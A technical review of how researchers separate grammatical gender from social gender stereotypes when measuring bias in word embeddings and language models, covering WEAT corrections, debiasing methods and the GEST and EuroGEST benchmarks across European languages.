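They also compared masculine and feminine nouns for objects in German and Spanish, such as the words for the sun and the moon. *d* was 1.9 in both languages, close to the maximum of 2.0. No stereotype connects these objects with men or women, yet their nouns produced a larger gender effect than career and family words did in English.

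To see how grammar and topic interact, they chose five masculine and five feminine nouns for each topic. Among masculine nouns, the difference between career and family disappeared, with a test statistic of −0.03 in German and 0.01 in Spanish. Among feminine nouns, the statistic was 0.80 in German and 0.19 in Spanish, and the German result was significant (*d* = 1.1, *p* = 0.04).

### Why the German result doesn't show an absence of bias

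The first German result is not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08), but this does not show that German text is fairer than English text. The effect size of 0.85 is large by the usual convention, which counts anything over 0.8 as large. A random division of the words would produce a difference this big about 8% of the time, so the result narrowly misses the customary 5% limit.

The formula for *d* also makes the same stereotype look smaller in a gendered language. WEAT divides the difference between the two groups of words by the standard deviation of all the scores, and grammatical gender increases that spread. Suppose, with invented figures, that English career words score 0.08 higher on average than family words and that all the scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. Then *d* is 0.08/0.05 = 1.6. Suppose also that grammatical gender adds 0.08 to the score of every masculine noun and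 subtracts 0.08 from every feminine one, with the two genders equally common in both lists. Career words still score 0.08 higher on average, but the standard deviation rises to about 0.094, and *d* falls to 0.85. These two values of *d* happen to match the English and German results, but nobody has shown that a larger spread explains the German one.

If the genders are not equally common in both lists, grammar also raises or lowers the difference itself. Comparing feminine nouns only with other feminine nouns avoids both problems, and in German that comparison did find the stereotype. The evidence is thin because it rests on five nouns per topic, and McCurdy and Serbetçi don't explain why masculine nouns didn't show it. The German data are therefore compatible with a stereotype as strong as the English one or a weaker one, and the combined test can't distinguish between them.

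McCurdy and Serbetçi also trained embeddings on lemmatized subtitles, in which a program had reduced every word to its dictionary form, so that Spanish *la* and *el* became the same word. The test statistic for grammatical gender fell from 2.62 in German and 2.38 in Spanish to less than 0.2. The career-family effect also shrank in English and German. English nouns have no grammatical gender, so removing it can't explain the English result. The program had replaced *she* with *he*, which removes evidence of how people write about women. Lemmatization, at least in this form, therefore removes some social bias from the data along with grammatical gender.

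### Separating grammatical gender from the gender direction

Another approach leaves the text unchanged and corrects the direction along which the test scores words. Zhou, Shi and colleagues did this for Spanish and French Wikipedia embeddings in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (2019). They first computed a raw gender direction from pairs such as *mujer* ("woman") and *hombre* ("man"), as Bolukbasi and colleagues had done for English.

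They couldn't use pairs to find the grammatical direction, because a noun like *agua* ("water") has no masculine partner. Instead they collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns and applied linear discriminant analysis, a method that finds the direction that best separates two groups. This direction predicted the gender of nouns left out of the calculation with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

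The cosine between the raw gender direction and the grammatical direction was 0.389, so the two overlap without being the same. To remove the overlap, Zhou and colleagues subtracted the grammatical part from the raw direction:

$$\vec{d}_s=\vec{d}_{\text{PCA}}-\langle\vec{d}_{\text{PCA}},\vec{d}_g\rangle\,\vec{d}_g$$

Here $\vec{d}_{\text{PCA}}$ is the raw gender direction, $\vec{d}_g$ is the grammatical direction, and the angle brackets denote the inner product, which measures how far one vector extends along the other. The result, $\vec{d}_s$, is perpendicular to the grammatical direction. They call it the semantic gender direction, where "semantic gender" is the gender in a word's meaning.

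The quality of $\vec{d}_s$ depends on the nouns used to compute the grammatical direction $\vec{d}_g$. Zhou and colleagues give *water*, *table* and *woman* as examples of those nouns. Words like *woman* add some real gender meaning to $\vec{d}_g$, so the subtraction removes that meaning from $\vec{d}_s$ too.

### A worked example

A small case with invented numbers shows what the subtraction does. Let every word have only two coordinates, the first for grammar and the second for meaning, with positive values for masculine or male. The grammatical direction is (1, 0). The raw gender direction is (0.389, 0.921), which has the same overlap with grammar as in the real embeddings. The inner product of the two is 0.389, so the corrected direction is

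$$(0.389,\,0.921)-0.389\times(1,\,0)=(0,\,0.921)$$

A word's score is its inner product with the direction. For *enfermero* ("male nurse") at (0.5, 0.3), the raw score is 0.5 × 0.389 + 0.3 × 0.921 = 0.471. After the subtraction, only the second term, 0.276, is left.

| Word | Coordinates | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminine noun for an object | (−0.6, 0) | −0.233 | 0 |
| *enfermero* | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.471 | 0.276 |
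| *enfermera* | (−0.5, −0.6) | −0.747 | −0.553 |

Before the subtraction, the object noun looks clearly female, although its meaning has no gender. Afterwards it is neutral. The two words for a nurse keep their opposite signs, as they should, but *enfermera* leans female twice as strongly as *enfermero* leans male. Zhou and colleagues count that imbalance as bias.

### Comparing the two forms of a job title

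For a job title with two forms, they define the bias as the difference in strength between the two leanings:

$$b_w=\Bigl|\,\lvert s(\vec{w}_m,A,B)\rvert-\lvert s(\vec{w}_f,A,B)\rvert\,\Bigr|$$

The vectors $\vec{w}_m$ and $\vec{w}_f$ belong to the masculine and feminine forms, and *s* is the WEAT association with male words *A* and female words *B*. If we use the scores in the worked example as *s*, the bias of the nurse pair is 0.553 − 0.276, or about 0.28. It was about the same before grammatical gender was subtracted (0.747 − 0.471), because the example assigns the two forms equal and opposite grammatical effects, which cancel out.

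The cancellation is important because *s* uses ordinary word vectors, which still contain grammatical gender. In a plot of selected Spanish words, Zhou and colleagues found that the two forms of job titles do lie about equally far from zero along the grammatical direction, but the feminine forms lie farther out along the semantic direction. For nouns with only one form, such as *agua*, their measure is the absolute value of *s*, so nothing cancels out and the score still includes grammatical gender.

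The experiments compared the total score of all the masculine forms with the total score of all the feminine forms. This hides stereotypes that point in opposite directions. Suppose the masculine and feminine words for a nurse score 0.3 and −0.6, and those for an engineer score 0.6 and −0.3. In each pair, the form that fits the stereotype has the stronger score, but the totals are 0.9 and −0.9, which are equal in size, so the measured bias is zero. The combined score therefore shows only whether feminine job titles as a group lean more strongly than masculine ones.

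In the original embeddings, the totals differed by 3.69 across 58 occupations in Spanish and by 2.34 across 23 occupations in French. French looks less biased only because it has fewer occupations. The gap per occupation is about 0.06 in Spanish and 0.10 in French.

### Results of the correction

Zhou and colleagues then changed the word vectors. They removed the component along the semantic direction from nouns for things, and moved both forms of each job title along that direction until they were equally far from zero. In the worked example, adding 0.15 to the second coordinate of both words would put *enfermero* at 0.45 and *enfermera* at −0.45. Their grammatical coordinates stay at 0.5 and −0.5, so the vectors still show which article each word takes.

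They also tried a combined method that first debiases the English embedding, then aligns the Spanish or French embedding with it so that translations lie close together, and finally moves the job titles as before.

The first two rows of the table give the gap between the totals. The other rows come from a translation task in which a program had to find, for example, the Spanish word for a doctor that goes with *buena*, the feminine form of "good". It computed *doctor* − *good* + *buena* and ranked the Spanish words by their closeness to the result. The correct word scores 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if second and 1/3 if third, and these rows give the average score.

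| Measure | Original | Moved job titles | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between totals, Spanish | 3.69 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Gap between totals, French | 2.34 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Feminine titles, English to Spanish | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Masculine titles, English to Spanish | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Feminine titles, English to French | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Masculine titles, English to French | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

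A large drop in the first two rows was almost guaranteed, because the method makes the two forms symmetrical and the score measures symmetry. The translation task is better evidence because the method wasn't designed to improve it directly. On that task, the combined method closed 39% of the gap between masculine and feminine titles in Spanish and 33% in French. Part of the remaining gap may exist because feminine job titles are probably rarer in Wikipedia, so the program had less text to learn them from.

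Debiasing English and aligning Spanish or French with it, without moving the job titles, barely changed the gap between totals, which went from 3.69 to 3.57 in Spanish and stayed at 2.34 in French.

The corrected vectors remained useful for other purposes, as their agreement with human ratings of word similarity hardly changed (from 0.739 to 0.736 in Spanish). Zhou and colleagues also compared the bias of individual occupations in English and Spanish and found a rank correlation of 0.45. The words for nurses and mathematicians are biased toward the same gender in both languages, while those for chefs are biased toward opposite genders. English results are therefore somewhat informative about Spanish, but not reliable for a particular occupation.

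### Women and science in Polish and Spanish

In 2020 Toney-Wails and Caliskan found that Polish word vectors linked women with science and men with the humanities. Psychologists who test people in Poland find the opposite association. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan suspected that grammatical gender caused the reversal, and repeated the test in 2022 with fastText embeddings for five gendered languages. The association was again reversed in Polish (*d* = −0.26), and it was also reversed in Spanish (*d* = −0.32). A negative value means the association runs against the stereotype.

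The word lists explain much of this. All 18 words in the Spanish science list are feminine, including *física* ("physics"), *química* ("chemistry") and *ingeniería* ("engineering"). The humanities list includes masculine words such as *periodismo* ("journalism"), *baile* ("dance") and *dibujo* ("drawing"). The Polish lists are similar. If the vectors of feminine nouns tend to be closer to those of words for women, science will seem female in both languages whatever people write about scientists.

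Zhou and colleagues had corrected the measuring line and kept the grammar in the vectors. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan removed the grammar from the vectors themselves. They trained a linear classifier to separate 6,000 masculine and feminine nouns, after filtering out nouns for people and animals as well as they could. The classifier's dividing boundary has a direction at right angles to it, $\vec{d}_g$, and they subtracted from each vector the part along that direction:

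$$\vec{w}\,'=\vec{w}-\langle\vec{w},\vec{d}_g\rangle\,\vec{d}_g$$

The classifier initially identified a noun's gender with over 96% accuracy in every language. After its direction was subtracted once, a new classifier still reached 75% on average, so a single direction doesn't hold all the information about gender. Gonen and colleagues had encountered the same problem in Italian, where removing one gender direction barely changed the similarities between nouns. Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan therefore repeatedly trained a new classifier and subtracted its direction, until accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing.

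The table shows *d* before and after this process. For comparison, English vectors scored 0.88 on the science test and 1.66 on the career test.

| Language | Science and humanities, before | After | Career and family, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.77 | 1.14 |
| German | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Italian | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Polish | −0.26 | −0.07 | 0.59 | 0.91 |
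| Spanish | −0.32 | 0.04 | 1.31 | 1.52 |

Removing grammatical gender raised every bias score in the five languages, by 0.24 on average, so a researcher who used the unadjusted scores would have underestimated the stereotypes. The effect depends on the words in the test, however: the score should rise if the science words are feminine nouns, but would probably fall if they are mostly masculine.

The scores of individual words also changed. *Fuerza* ("strength") is a feminine noun for a trait that people associate with men. Removing grammatical gender moved its score from 1.0, strongly female, to −0.01, so the word became neutral rather than stereotypically male.

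### What the removal left unexplained

The Polish and Spanish science scores rose only to about zero and are not statistically different from it, so the vectors no longer contradict the stereotype but don't show it either. Among the other three languages, only the German science result is significant (*p* = 0.02). Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan count French and Italian as matching the human results because the sign is the same, although *p* is 0.10 for French and 0.15 for Italian.

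One test of how much grammatical gender remained in the word vectors after its attempted removal used pairs of nouns with similar meanings and opposite genders, such as the Italian words for molecule and atom. It measured how strongly the feminine nouns were associated with words like *mother*. The effect was between 1.55 and 1.85 before the removal. It fell to 0.40 in French, 0.30 in German and 0.58 in Italian, but only to 1.34 in Polish and 1.23 in Spanish, so grammar may still be hiding a stereotype in those two languages. Even when a classifier can no longer guess a noun's gender, gender may still affect the scores.

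Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan point out that their method assumes two genders while Polish has at least three. That may be part of the problem in Polish, but it can't explain the result for Spanish, which has two genders, or the success in German, which has three.

They also consider that the near-zero scores may be accurate. In 2021, women made up 47% of scientists and engineers in Spain and 46% in Poland, compared with 39% in France, 37% in Germany and 21% in Italy. But people in Spain and Poland associate science with men when psychologists test them, and the Polish association is the strongest of the five. The leftover grammar and the employment figures are both plausible explanations, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

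Removing grammatical gender from the word vectors also changed results on tests unrelated to gender. One standard test checks whether flowers are closer than insects to pleasant words. In Polish, *d* rose from 1.00 to 1.34 on this test and from 0.71 to 1.19 on a similar test with musical instruments and weapons. Scores in the other languages changed little. Comparisons of other kinds of bias may therefore also need a check for the effects of grammatical gender, at least in Polish.

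### Vectors that change with the sentence

Newer models such as BERT compute a separate vector for a word in each sentence, so the word has no single vector to correct. In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts* (June 2026), Xiao and Li extended the separation to four such models in Spanish and French. They also criticised EuroGEST, a stereotype test for 30 European languages, for treating grammatical gender and gender in meaning as the same thing.

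They collected about 6,000 nouns for things in each language and placed each one in ten fixed sentences that do little more than mention or describe the thing. They also took sentences from Wikipedia, where the topic can add other associations. From each set they computed a grammatical direction in three ways. The simplest subtracts the average vector of the feminine nouns from that of the masculine nouns. The second uses linear discriminant analysis, as Zhou and colleagues did, and the third uses a linear classifier like the one Omrani Sabbaghi and Caliskan used.

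A good method should remove the gender difference between nouns for things and keep the difference between job titles such as *actor* and *actriz*. Xiao and Li score the first as noun reduction and the second as occupation preservation:

$$R_{\text{noun}}=1-\frac{\text{noun gap after}}{\text{noun gap before}}\qquad P_{\text{occ}}=\frac{\text{occupation gap after}}{\text{occupation gap before}}$$

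Both are best at 1. The main score is their harmonic mean, $2RP/(R+P)$, which is low if either is low. A method that changed nothing would preserve occupations perfectly but get a main score of 0, because it would not reduce the noun gap.

The definition of the gap is inconsistent. One passage measures it along the grammatical direction, the very part the method has just removed. Every gap would then be zero and occupation preservation would be 0. Another passage uses the semantic gender direction, and only that version fits the reported results:

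| Method | Noun reduction | Occupation preservation | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between averages | 0.930 | 0.821 | 0.870 |
| Linear classifier | 0.767 | 0.795 | 0.771 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.442 | 0.869 | 0.578 |

Xiao and Li conclude that grammatical gender in these models works like a general shift between two groups of nouns. But the measure may favour the winning method. If the noun gap is the difference between the two groups' average scores, subtracting the direction between their averages necessarily brings it close to zero. The gender of individual nouns could still be recoverable from their vectors, as it was in the older embeddings after one subtraction.

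With the winning method and the fixed sentences, the main score ranged from 0.855 for two multilingual models in French to 0.949 for BETO, a Spanish version of BERT. Xiao and Li conclude that fixed sentences are better than natural text. Noun reduction was indeed higher with fixed sentences in all six combinations of model and language, but the main score was higher with the Wikipedia sentences in three of the six. Giving less weight to nouns with a strong gender association of their own made little difference overall.

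High occupation preservation doesn't show how biased a model is. The gap between *actor* and *actriz* reflects that one word refers to a man and the other to a woman, as well as any stereotype about the job. Xiao and Li didn't repeat the career or science tests after the separation, so their work doesn't show whether those scores would rise as they did in the older vectors. The four models date from about 2018 to 2020 and are much smaller than current chatbots. Xiao and Li also caution that their findings may depend on the two-gender system of Spanish and French, and they did not test German or Polish.

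## Sentence tests that compare masculine and feminine wording

Tests that compare sentences depend on minimal pairs, which are harder to write in some languages than in others. In English, changing one pronoun is usually enough. In Spanish or Russian, changing the gender can affect several words, and in Finnish it may affect none.

### One sentence in three languages

| Language | About a man | About a woman | Words that differ |
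|---|---|---|---|
| English | He is a good nurse. | She is a good nurse. | 1 of 5 |
| Spanish | Él es un buen enfermero. | Ella es una buena enfermera. | 4 of 5 |
| Finnish | Hän on hyvä sairaanhoitaja. | Hän on hyvä sairaanhoitaja. | 0 of 4 |

Verbs can change too. For "I cried", a Russian man says *ya plakal* and a woman says *ya plakala*.

The CrowS-Pairs scoring method does not work on the Spanish pair because it adds up the probabilities of only the words that both sentences share. In English, those words include *nurse*, so the score shows whether the model gives *nurse* a higher probability after *she* than after *he*. In Spanish, the job title also changes with gender, so the only shared word is *es* ("is") and the score leaves the job title out.

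A researcher could score the whole sentence instead, but then the result also depends on how common each word form is and how long each sentence is. Models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a sentence's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so each extra token lowers it. In an invented example, every token has a log-probability of −2. The masculine sentence has six tokens, and the feminine one has seven because the model splits a rarer feminine noun in two. The totals are −12 and −14, so the masculine sentence is about 7.4 times as likely, although no stereotype is involved.

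Dividing each total by the number of tokens makes the scores of these two sentences equal again. It can also overcorrect, because the second half of a split word is often easy to guess from the first. If the extra token had a log-probability of −0.1, the averages would be −2 and −1.73, and the feminine sentence would score higher.

English sentence pairs that differ only in "he" and "she" become identical in Finnish, which uses *hän* for both. Every model therefore gives the two Finnish versions the same probability and looks perfectly fair, however strong its stereotypes. A Finnish test needs words like *mies* ("man") and *nainen* ("woman") to create a contrast.

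### German job titles

In *Unmasking Contextual Stereotypes*, Bartl, Nissim and Gatt (2020) ran the same test in English and German and got a usable result only in English. They wrote five sentence patterns, such as "[person] works as a [profession]", and filled them with 18 expressions for people (like "my mother") and 60 professions, which gave 5,400 sentences per language. In the United States in 2019, women held at least 88% of the jobs in 20 of these professions, less than 4% in another 20, and about half in the rest.

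For each sentence, they hid the word for the person and recorded the probability that BERT gave it. Then they hid the profession as well and recorded the probability again. The association is the logarithm of the ratio:

$$\text{association}=\log\frac{P(\text{person word, profession visible})}{P(\text{person word, profession hidden})}$$

A positive score means that seeing the profession made the person word likelier. The division cancels any general preference BERT has for *he* over *she*. The average scores were:

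| Professions | English, female words | English, male words | German, female words | German, male words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly women | 0.50 | −0.68 | 2.05 | 1.34 |
| Balanced | −0.35 | 0.05 | 2.14 | 1.36 |
| Mostly men | −0.83 | 0.16 | 2.14 | 1.46 |

In English, female words score 1.18 higher than male words for professions held mostly by women and 0.99 lower for those held mostly by men. In German, female words score 0.71 higher for the first group and 0.68 higher for the second, so the gap between female and male words barely depends on who usually does the job.

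Bartl and colleagues attribute this to agreement. Their German sentences always use the form of the job title that matches the person's gender, as in *Meine Mutter, die Feuerwehrfrau* ("my mother, the firefighter"). *Feuerwehrfrau* therefore indicates that the hidden word refers to a woman, whatever people think about firefighters. On average, showing the model the job title made female words about eight times as likely and male words about four times as likely. Bartl and colleagues suggest that feminine titles have the stronger effect because most of them add the suffix *-in* to the basic, masculine form.

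They conclude that the method doesn't suit German, which explains the numbers better than German BERT having no stereotypes. The grammar had already determined the gender, so a stereotype could have little effect. The professions were grouped by American employment figures, which may fit Germany less well, but that can't explain why all six German scores are above 1.

Cancelling the model's general preference also means not counting that preference as bias. Delobelle and colleagues describe an earlier test of RobBERT, a Dutch model, that took the opposite approach. In that test, a general preference for male pronouns counted as bias, but a link between pronouns and professions was considered normal in a gendered language.

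The gendered form of a job title still affects newer models. In *Mind the Gap*, Kononykhina, Haensch and Kreuter (2025) used several such models to assign German job titles to the occupation codes that survey researchers use. Changing the form, for example from *Autor* to *Autorin* ("author"), changed the list of top five codes for 54% to 82% of titles, depending on the model.

### Sixteen stereotypes in the first person

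*Women Are Beautiful, Men Are Leaders* (Pikuliak, Hrckova and colleagues, 2023) avoids relying on job titles. Its test set, GEST, consists of first-person English sentences, such as "I am emotional", that fit a speaker of any gender. A model translating this sentence into Slovak has to choose between *Som emotívny* for a man and *Som emotívna* for a woman, and the choice shows which gender it associates with being emotional.

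The team interviewed five gender experts and reviewed the literature, which produced a list of more than 100 stereotypes. They grouped these into 16:

- Women are emotional, gentle, empathetic, neat, social, weak and beautiful.
- Men are tough, self-confident, professional, rational, providers, leaders, childish, sexual and strong.

Five professional translators then wrote about 50 sentences each for every stereotype. Without knowing the intended stereotype, team members first judged which gender each sentence suggested. They then judged whether the sentence fitted the stereotype. They removed 323 sentences at this stage and another 114 that were not in the first person singular, which left 3,565.

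To test models in English, Pikuliak and colleagues put each sentence in a frame such as "he said" or "she said". For nine Slavic languages, they used similar frames to get masculine and feminine machine translations. They kept a pair only if exactly one word differed and both forms of that word began with the same letter, which left about 2,970 pairs per language. They then tested five multilingual masked models, each only on pairs that differed in a single token, so that length couldn't affect the comparison. This reduced the set to about 1,800 pairs per language. The one-word rule also excludes sentences in which several words show the speaker's gender, so the test covers only the simplest kind of agreement.

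For English, some outside evidence suggests that GEST measures a real tendency. Across 11 masked models, its scores correlated at 0.95 with scores on WinoBias, a test of whether models link pronouns to stereotyped occupations. Pikuliak and colleagues report no such comparison for the Slavic languages.

A model's output may also depend on a sentence's topic rather than what the sentence claims. "I did not let my emotions take over" fits a male stereotype, but it mentions emotions. To test the effect of topic, Pikuliak and colleagues selected 166 sentences that fit male stereotypes and contain family words such as "kids". They divided the probability of the masculine word by that of the feminine word. For English models that generate text, this ratio averaged 1.16 for male stereotypes and 0.96 for both female stereotypes and the family sentences. Some of what GEST measures may therefore be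 a simple association between women and certain words.

### From GEST to EuroGEST

*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) extended GEST to 30 European languages. Twenty of the languages mark gender on adjectives, nouns or verbs. Six, including English, mark it only on pronouns, and four, such as Finnish, mark it on none of these.

Even in gendered languages, men and women word many first-person sentences the same way. In Italian, both say *Ho fondato la mia azienda quando avevo 18 anni* ("I started my own company when I was 18"). But for "I gave up", a man says *mi sono arreso* and a woman says *mi sono arresa*. Rowe and colleagues therefore had to identify which sentences show gender in each language. They put each English sentence in two frames, "the man said" and "the woman said", and translated both versions with Google Translate. They discarded translations that scored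 below 0.85 on COMET, a program that estimates translation quality. If the two remaining translations were identical, they labelled the sentence neutral. If the translations differed in one word by no more than two letters, they kept them as a gendered pair. They dropped all other sentences.

When a sentence reads the same for a male and a female speaker, the contrast again has to come from a frame around it. For "I overreact", the Finnish pair uses a noun frame, *"Ylireagoin," mies sanoi* ("the man said") and *"Ylireagoin," nainen sanoi* ("the woman said"). Pronoun frames don't work in Finnish, Estonian, Hungarian or Turkish, which use the same word for "he" and "she", or in Greek and Spanish, which normally omit the pronoun here. Rowe and colleagues left Turkish out of the experiments because the noun frame didn't work there either.

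EuroGEST has about 71,000 sentences. According to the poster by Rowe and colleagues, about 56,000 are neutral and 15,000 gendered. (The first version of the paper reverses these figures, but the languages without gendered forms alone supply more than 15,000 neutral sentences.) So only about a fifth of the set tests gendered wording within the sentence, and the rest depends on the frames.

Sorting rules simple enough to work across 20 gendered languages can mishandle some sentences. French *Je suis beau* and *Je suis belle* ("I am beautiful") differ by more than two letters, so the rule would drop them, although beauty is one of the stereotypes in the test. The rule for neutral sentences can also fail. If Google Translate ignores "the woman said" and uses the masculine form both times, the two translations match, and the rule labels a masculine sentence "neutral". Its feminine version then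 has a woman describing herself in the masculine, to which a model would assign a low probability for grammatical reasons.

Expert translators checked 100 sentences per language to see how common such errors are. They gave the translations an average score of 90.1 out of 100 and judged 95.9% of the gender labels correct, or 94.5% in the gendered languages. Rowe and colleagues excluded Maltese, which had the lowest share of correct labels at 85%, leaving 28 languages. Errors at this rate probably add noise more than they create a stereotype. However, the translators checked only the wording and labels, not whether people in their country hold the stereotype.

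Satheesh, Klug and colleagues (2025) machine-translated English sentence patterns to build *GG-BBQ*, a German test of gender bias in question answering, and found that manually correcting the translations was crucial because of German grammatical gender.

### How EuroGEST scores a pair

For each version of a sentence, the model gives a probability for every token based on the words before it. Rowe and colleagues add up the logarithms, divide by the number of tokens *n*, and convert the average back into a probability:

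$$\bar p(S)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\right)$$

The masculine rate is the masculine version's share of the total for the two versions:

$$r=\frac{\bar p(S_{\text{masc}})}{\bar p(S_{\text{masc}})+\bar p(S_{\text{fem}})}$$

A rate of 0.5 means both versions are equally likely under the model. For each stereotype, Rowe and colleagues take the geometric mean of the rates of all its sentences.

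Dividing by *n* makes the same preference look weaker in a longer sentence, and so also in a language whose words the model splits into more pieces. Suppose the masculine form is 2.7 times as likely as the feminine form, and the other tokens have the same probabilities in both versions. The masculine rate is then 0.55 in a sentence of 5 tokens and 0.51 in a sentence of 20 tokens.

### Why the raw masculine rate misleads

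A rate above 0.5 is not reliable evidence of male bias, as the results for Aya 8B, one of the models in the study, show. With English pronoun frames, its rates ranged from 0.43 for sentences about female stereotypes to 0.57 for those about male stereotypes. With almost the same sentences in Swedish, they ranged from 0.21 to 0.38. Judged against 0.5, the Swedish rates would mean that Aya associates even leadership and toughness with women. It is more likely that Aya generally assigns a higher probability to the Swedish frame with "she", whatever the sentence is about.

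Grammar and spelling also shift the rate. In French and Russian, the rate was much higher for sentences with gendered wording than for neutral sentences in frames, and especially low with noun frames. Rowe and colleagues suggest that *dit l'homme* ("said the man") may get a lower probability than *dit la femme* ("said the woman") because of its shortened article and apostrophe. Some of the printed Russian, Ukrainian and Polish frames for women mistakenly have a masculine verb, which can also matter because a model would normally give an ungrammatical sentence a lower probability.

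Pikuliak and colleagues had already warned that the absolute rates can't be interpreted, because the test compares two words without adjusting for how probable each is in general and leaves out all the other words that could express gender. They therefore compare rates only with other rates from the same model and language, and EuroGEST does the same.

### Ranks, a default rate and a ratio

The simplest correction is to rank the 16 stereotypes in each language by their rates, from most masculine to most feminine. The order stays the same even if a model gives every Swedish sentence a low rate. However, a ranking leaves out the size of the differences, and even random scores can be ranked. Rankings become informative when they are similar across many languages.

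Rowe and colleagues measure a stereotype's strength against a default masculine rate, which is the rate a model would give in a language if the topic made no difference. They estimate this default by averaging the rates of seven female and seven male stereotypes. A stereotype's strength is how far its rate departs from the default in the expected direction. In their example, the default is 0.60 and the sentences about women being neat have a rate of 0.45, so that stereotype has a strength of 0.15. The average only approximates a neutral point. If the male stereotypes in the test are stronger than the female ones, they raise the default and make the female ones look stronger than they are.

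The third correction combines everything into one number per model, the stereotype rate. It divides the average masculine rate for male stereotypes, $q_m$, by that for female stereotypes, $q_f$:

$$g_s=\frac{q_m}{q_f}$$

A ratio of 1 means no stereotyping on average, and a ratio above 1 means that the masculine version becomes more likely when the sentence fits a male stereotype. In GEST, this ratio completely removed the effect of a general preference for masculine forms. GEST calculated the masculine rate by dividing the masculine probability by the feminine one, so if that preference triples the masculine probability in a language, both $q_m$ and $q_f$ triple and their ratio stays the same.

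EuroGEST uses shares between 0 and 1, so a language's overall preference for masculine forms doesn't fully cancel out of the score. Suppose the masculine version is 1.2 times as likely as the feminine one for male stereotypes and 0.8 times as likely for female stereotypes. The masculine shares are then 0.545 and 0.444, and $g_s$ is 1.23. In a language where masculine forms are three times as likely across the board, the ratios become 3.6 and 2.4, the shares become 0.783 and 0.706, and $g_s$ falls to 1.11. The stereotype is equally strong in both languages, but the second score is only about half as far above 1. Because both scores stay above 1, EuroGEST can show that a model stereotypes in both Polish and English, but not in which language it stereotypes more.

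### Which stereotypes appeared

Rowe and colleagues tested 24 models from the Qwen, Llama, EuroLLM, Salamandra, Aya and Teuken families. They conclude that 13 of the 16 stereotypes are present across the models and all 28 languages. The strongest are that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are leaders, strong, tough and professional.

The other three stereotypes, that women are weak, that men are providers, and that men are sexual, had weak or reversed effects. For the last, both teams suggest that because writers often sexualise women, a model may link sentences about sex with women even when the sentences express a stereotype about men.

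The rankings cover 23 languages and three models built for European languages, and they also have exceptions in individual languages. In Czech, all three models reversed the stereotype that men are childish, and in Greek, they all reversed the stereotype that women are social. Other exceptions depended on the model. In Slovak, the link between men and strength was weak in EuroLLM but strong in Teuken. The 13 stereotypes found are therefore general patterns, and any one of them may be weak or reversed in a given language.

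### Larger models, stronger stereotypes

Rowe and colleagues compared Qwen models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). All the stereotypes except the three weak ones grew stronger with size. The stereotype rate also rose with size in the other model families with several sizes. Pikuliak and colleagues had found the same trend in English. Sentence length is unlikely to explain the trend, because models in one family usually split text into tokens the same way.

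Larger models may score higher because stereotypes are patterns in text, and larger models learn patterns better. A small model that handles Latvian poorly does not clearly favor the masculine or feminine version, so its score is close to 1. Llama and Qwen scored higher in the languages they officially support than in others, which fits this explanation. Pikuliak and colleagues' English results also fit, since Phi-1, which learned only from text about programming, had an unusually low score for its size. A low stereotype rate is therefore a sign of fairness only if the model also handles the language well.

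Rowe and colleagues also found higher scores in models built for European languages than in Llama and Qwen, which they attribute to more exposure to stereotypes in those languages. The difference could also come from the number of tokens, because models built for Finnish or Latvian usually split words in those languages into fewer tokens, and this alone moves the scores away from 1.

The evidence on instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, is mixed. In EuroGEST, instruction tuning didn't consistently lower the scores and sometimes raised them. But when Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Vinaspre and colleagues (2025), in *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, asked five Llama-based models to recommend occupations in English, Spanish and German, the instruction-tuned models had the lowest and most stable bias. The two studies measured different things,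 and a model can learn to give balanced recommendations while still assigning a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence.

EuroGEST tested only models that are small by the standards of late 2026. Researchers would need separate tests to learn whether the trend continues in today's largest chatbots and whether it affects their answers.

### How much carries over from English

EuroGEST is good evidence that some English findings hold in other languages. The same associations with beauty and leadership appear in languages with very different grammar, including Finnish, Estonian and Hungarian. The word-vector results had left open whether stereotypes in gendered languages were really reversed or missing, but in EuroGEST most of the expected stereotypes do appear in those languages.

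The agreement across languages is less surprising than it looks, because every language gets translations of the same English sentences. The test can detect only the stereotypes on its list, so it would miss any others that exist in Polish. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the 16 stereotypes may be closer to the norms of English-speaking countries. The models are also multilingual, so an association learned mostly from English text may influence a model's Latvian too. The results therefore describe the models better than they describe what people write in Latvian. Models trained on only one language would be a better test of what people write in that language.

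Rowe and colleagues add that their frames may not sound equally natural in every language, that the test covers only women and men, and that sentence probabilities don't show how a model affects its users.

### The dispute over the labels

The criticism by Xiao and Li that EuroGEST confuses grammatical gender with gender in meaning is aimed at its masculine and feminine labels.

EuroGEST labels the forms speakers use about themselves as masculine or feminine. It doesn't label nouns like *luna* ("moon"), whose grammatical gender it would be a serious error to treat as a person's gender. The *-a* in *Som emotívna* agrees with a woman who is speaking, so its grammatical gender does express a person's gender. About four fifths of the sentences contain no such form, and grammatical gender can't explain the results in Finnish, Estonian or Hungarian, which don't have it.

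The objection is stronger when gendered and neutral sentences are averaged together. French sentences with gendered wording have much higher masculine rates than neutral ones in frames. A stereotype with many gendered sentences would therefore look more masculine than one with few, whatever the model associates with it. "I am beautiful" needs a gendered adjective in many languages, while "I led the team" often doesn't. Averaging them together would make beauty look less feminine, hiding part of a stereotype, and could exaggerate the result for other stereotypes.

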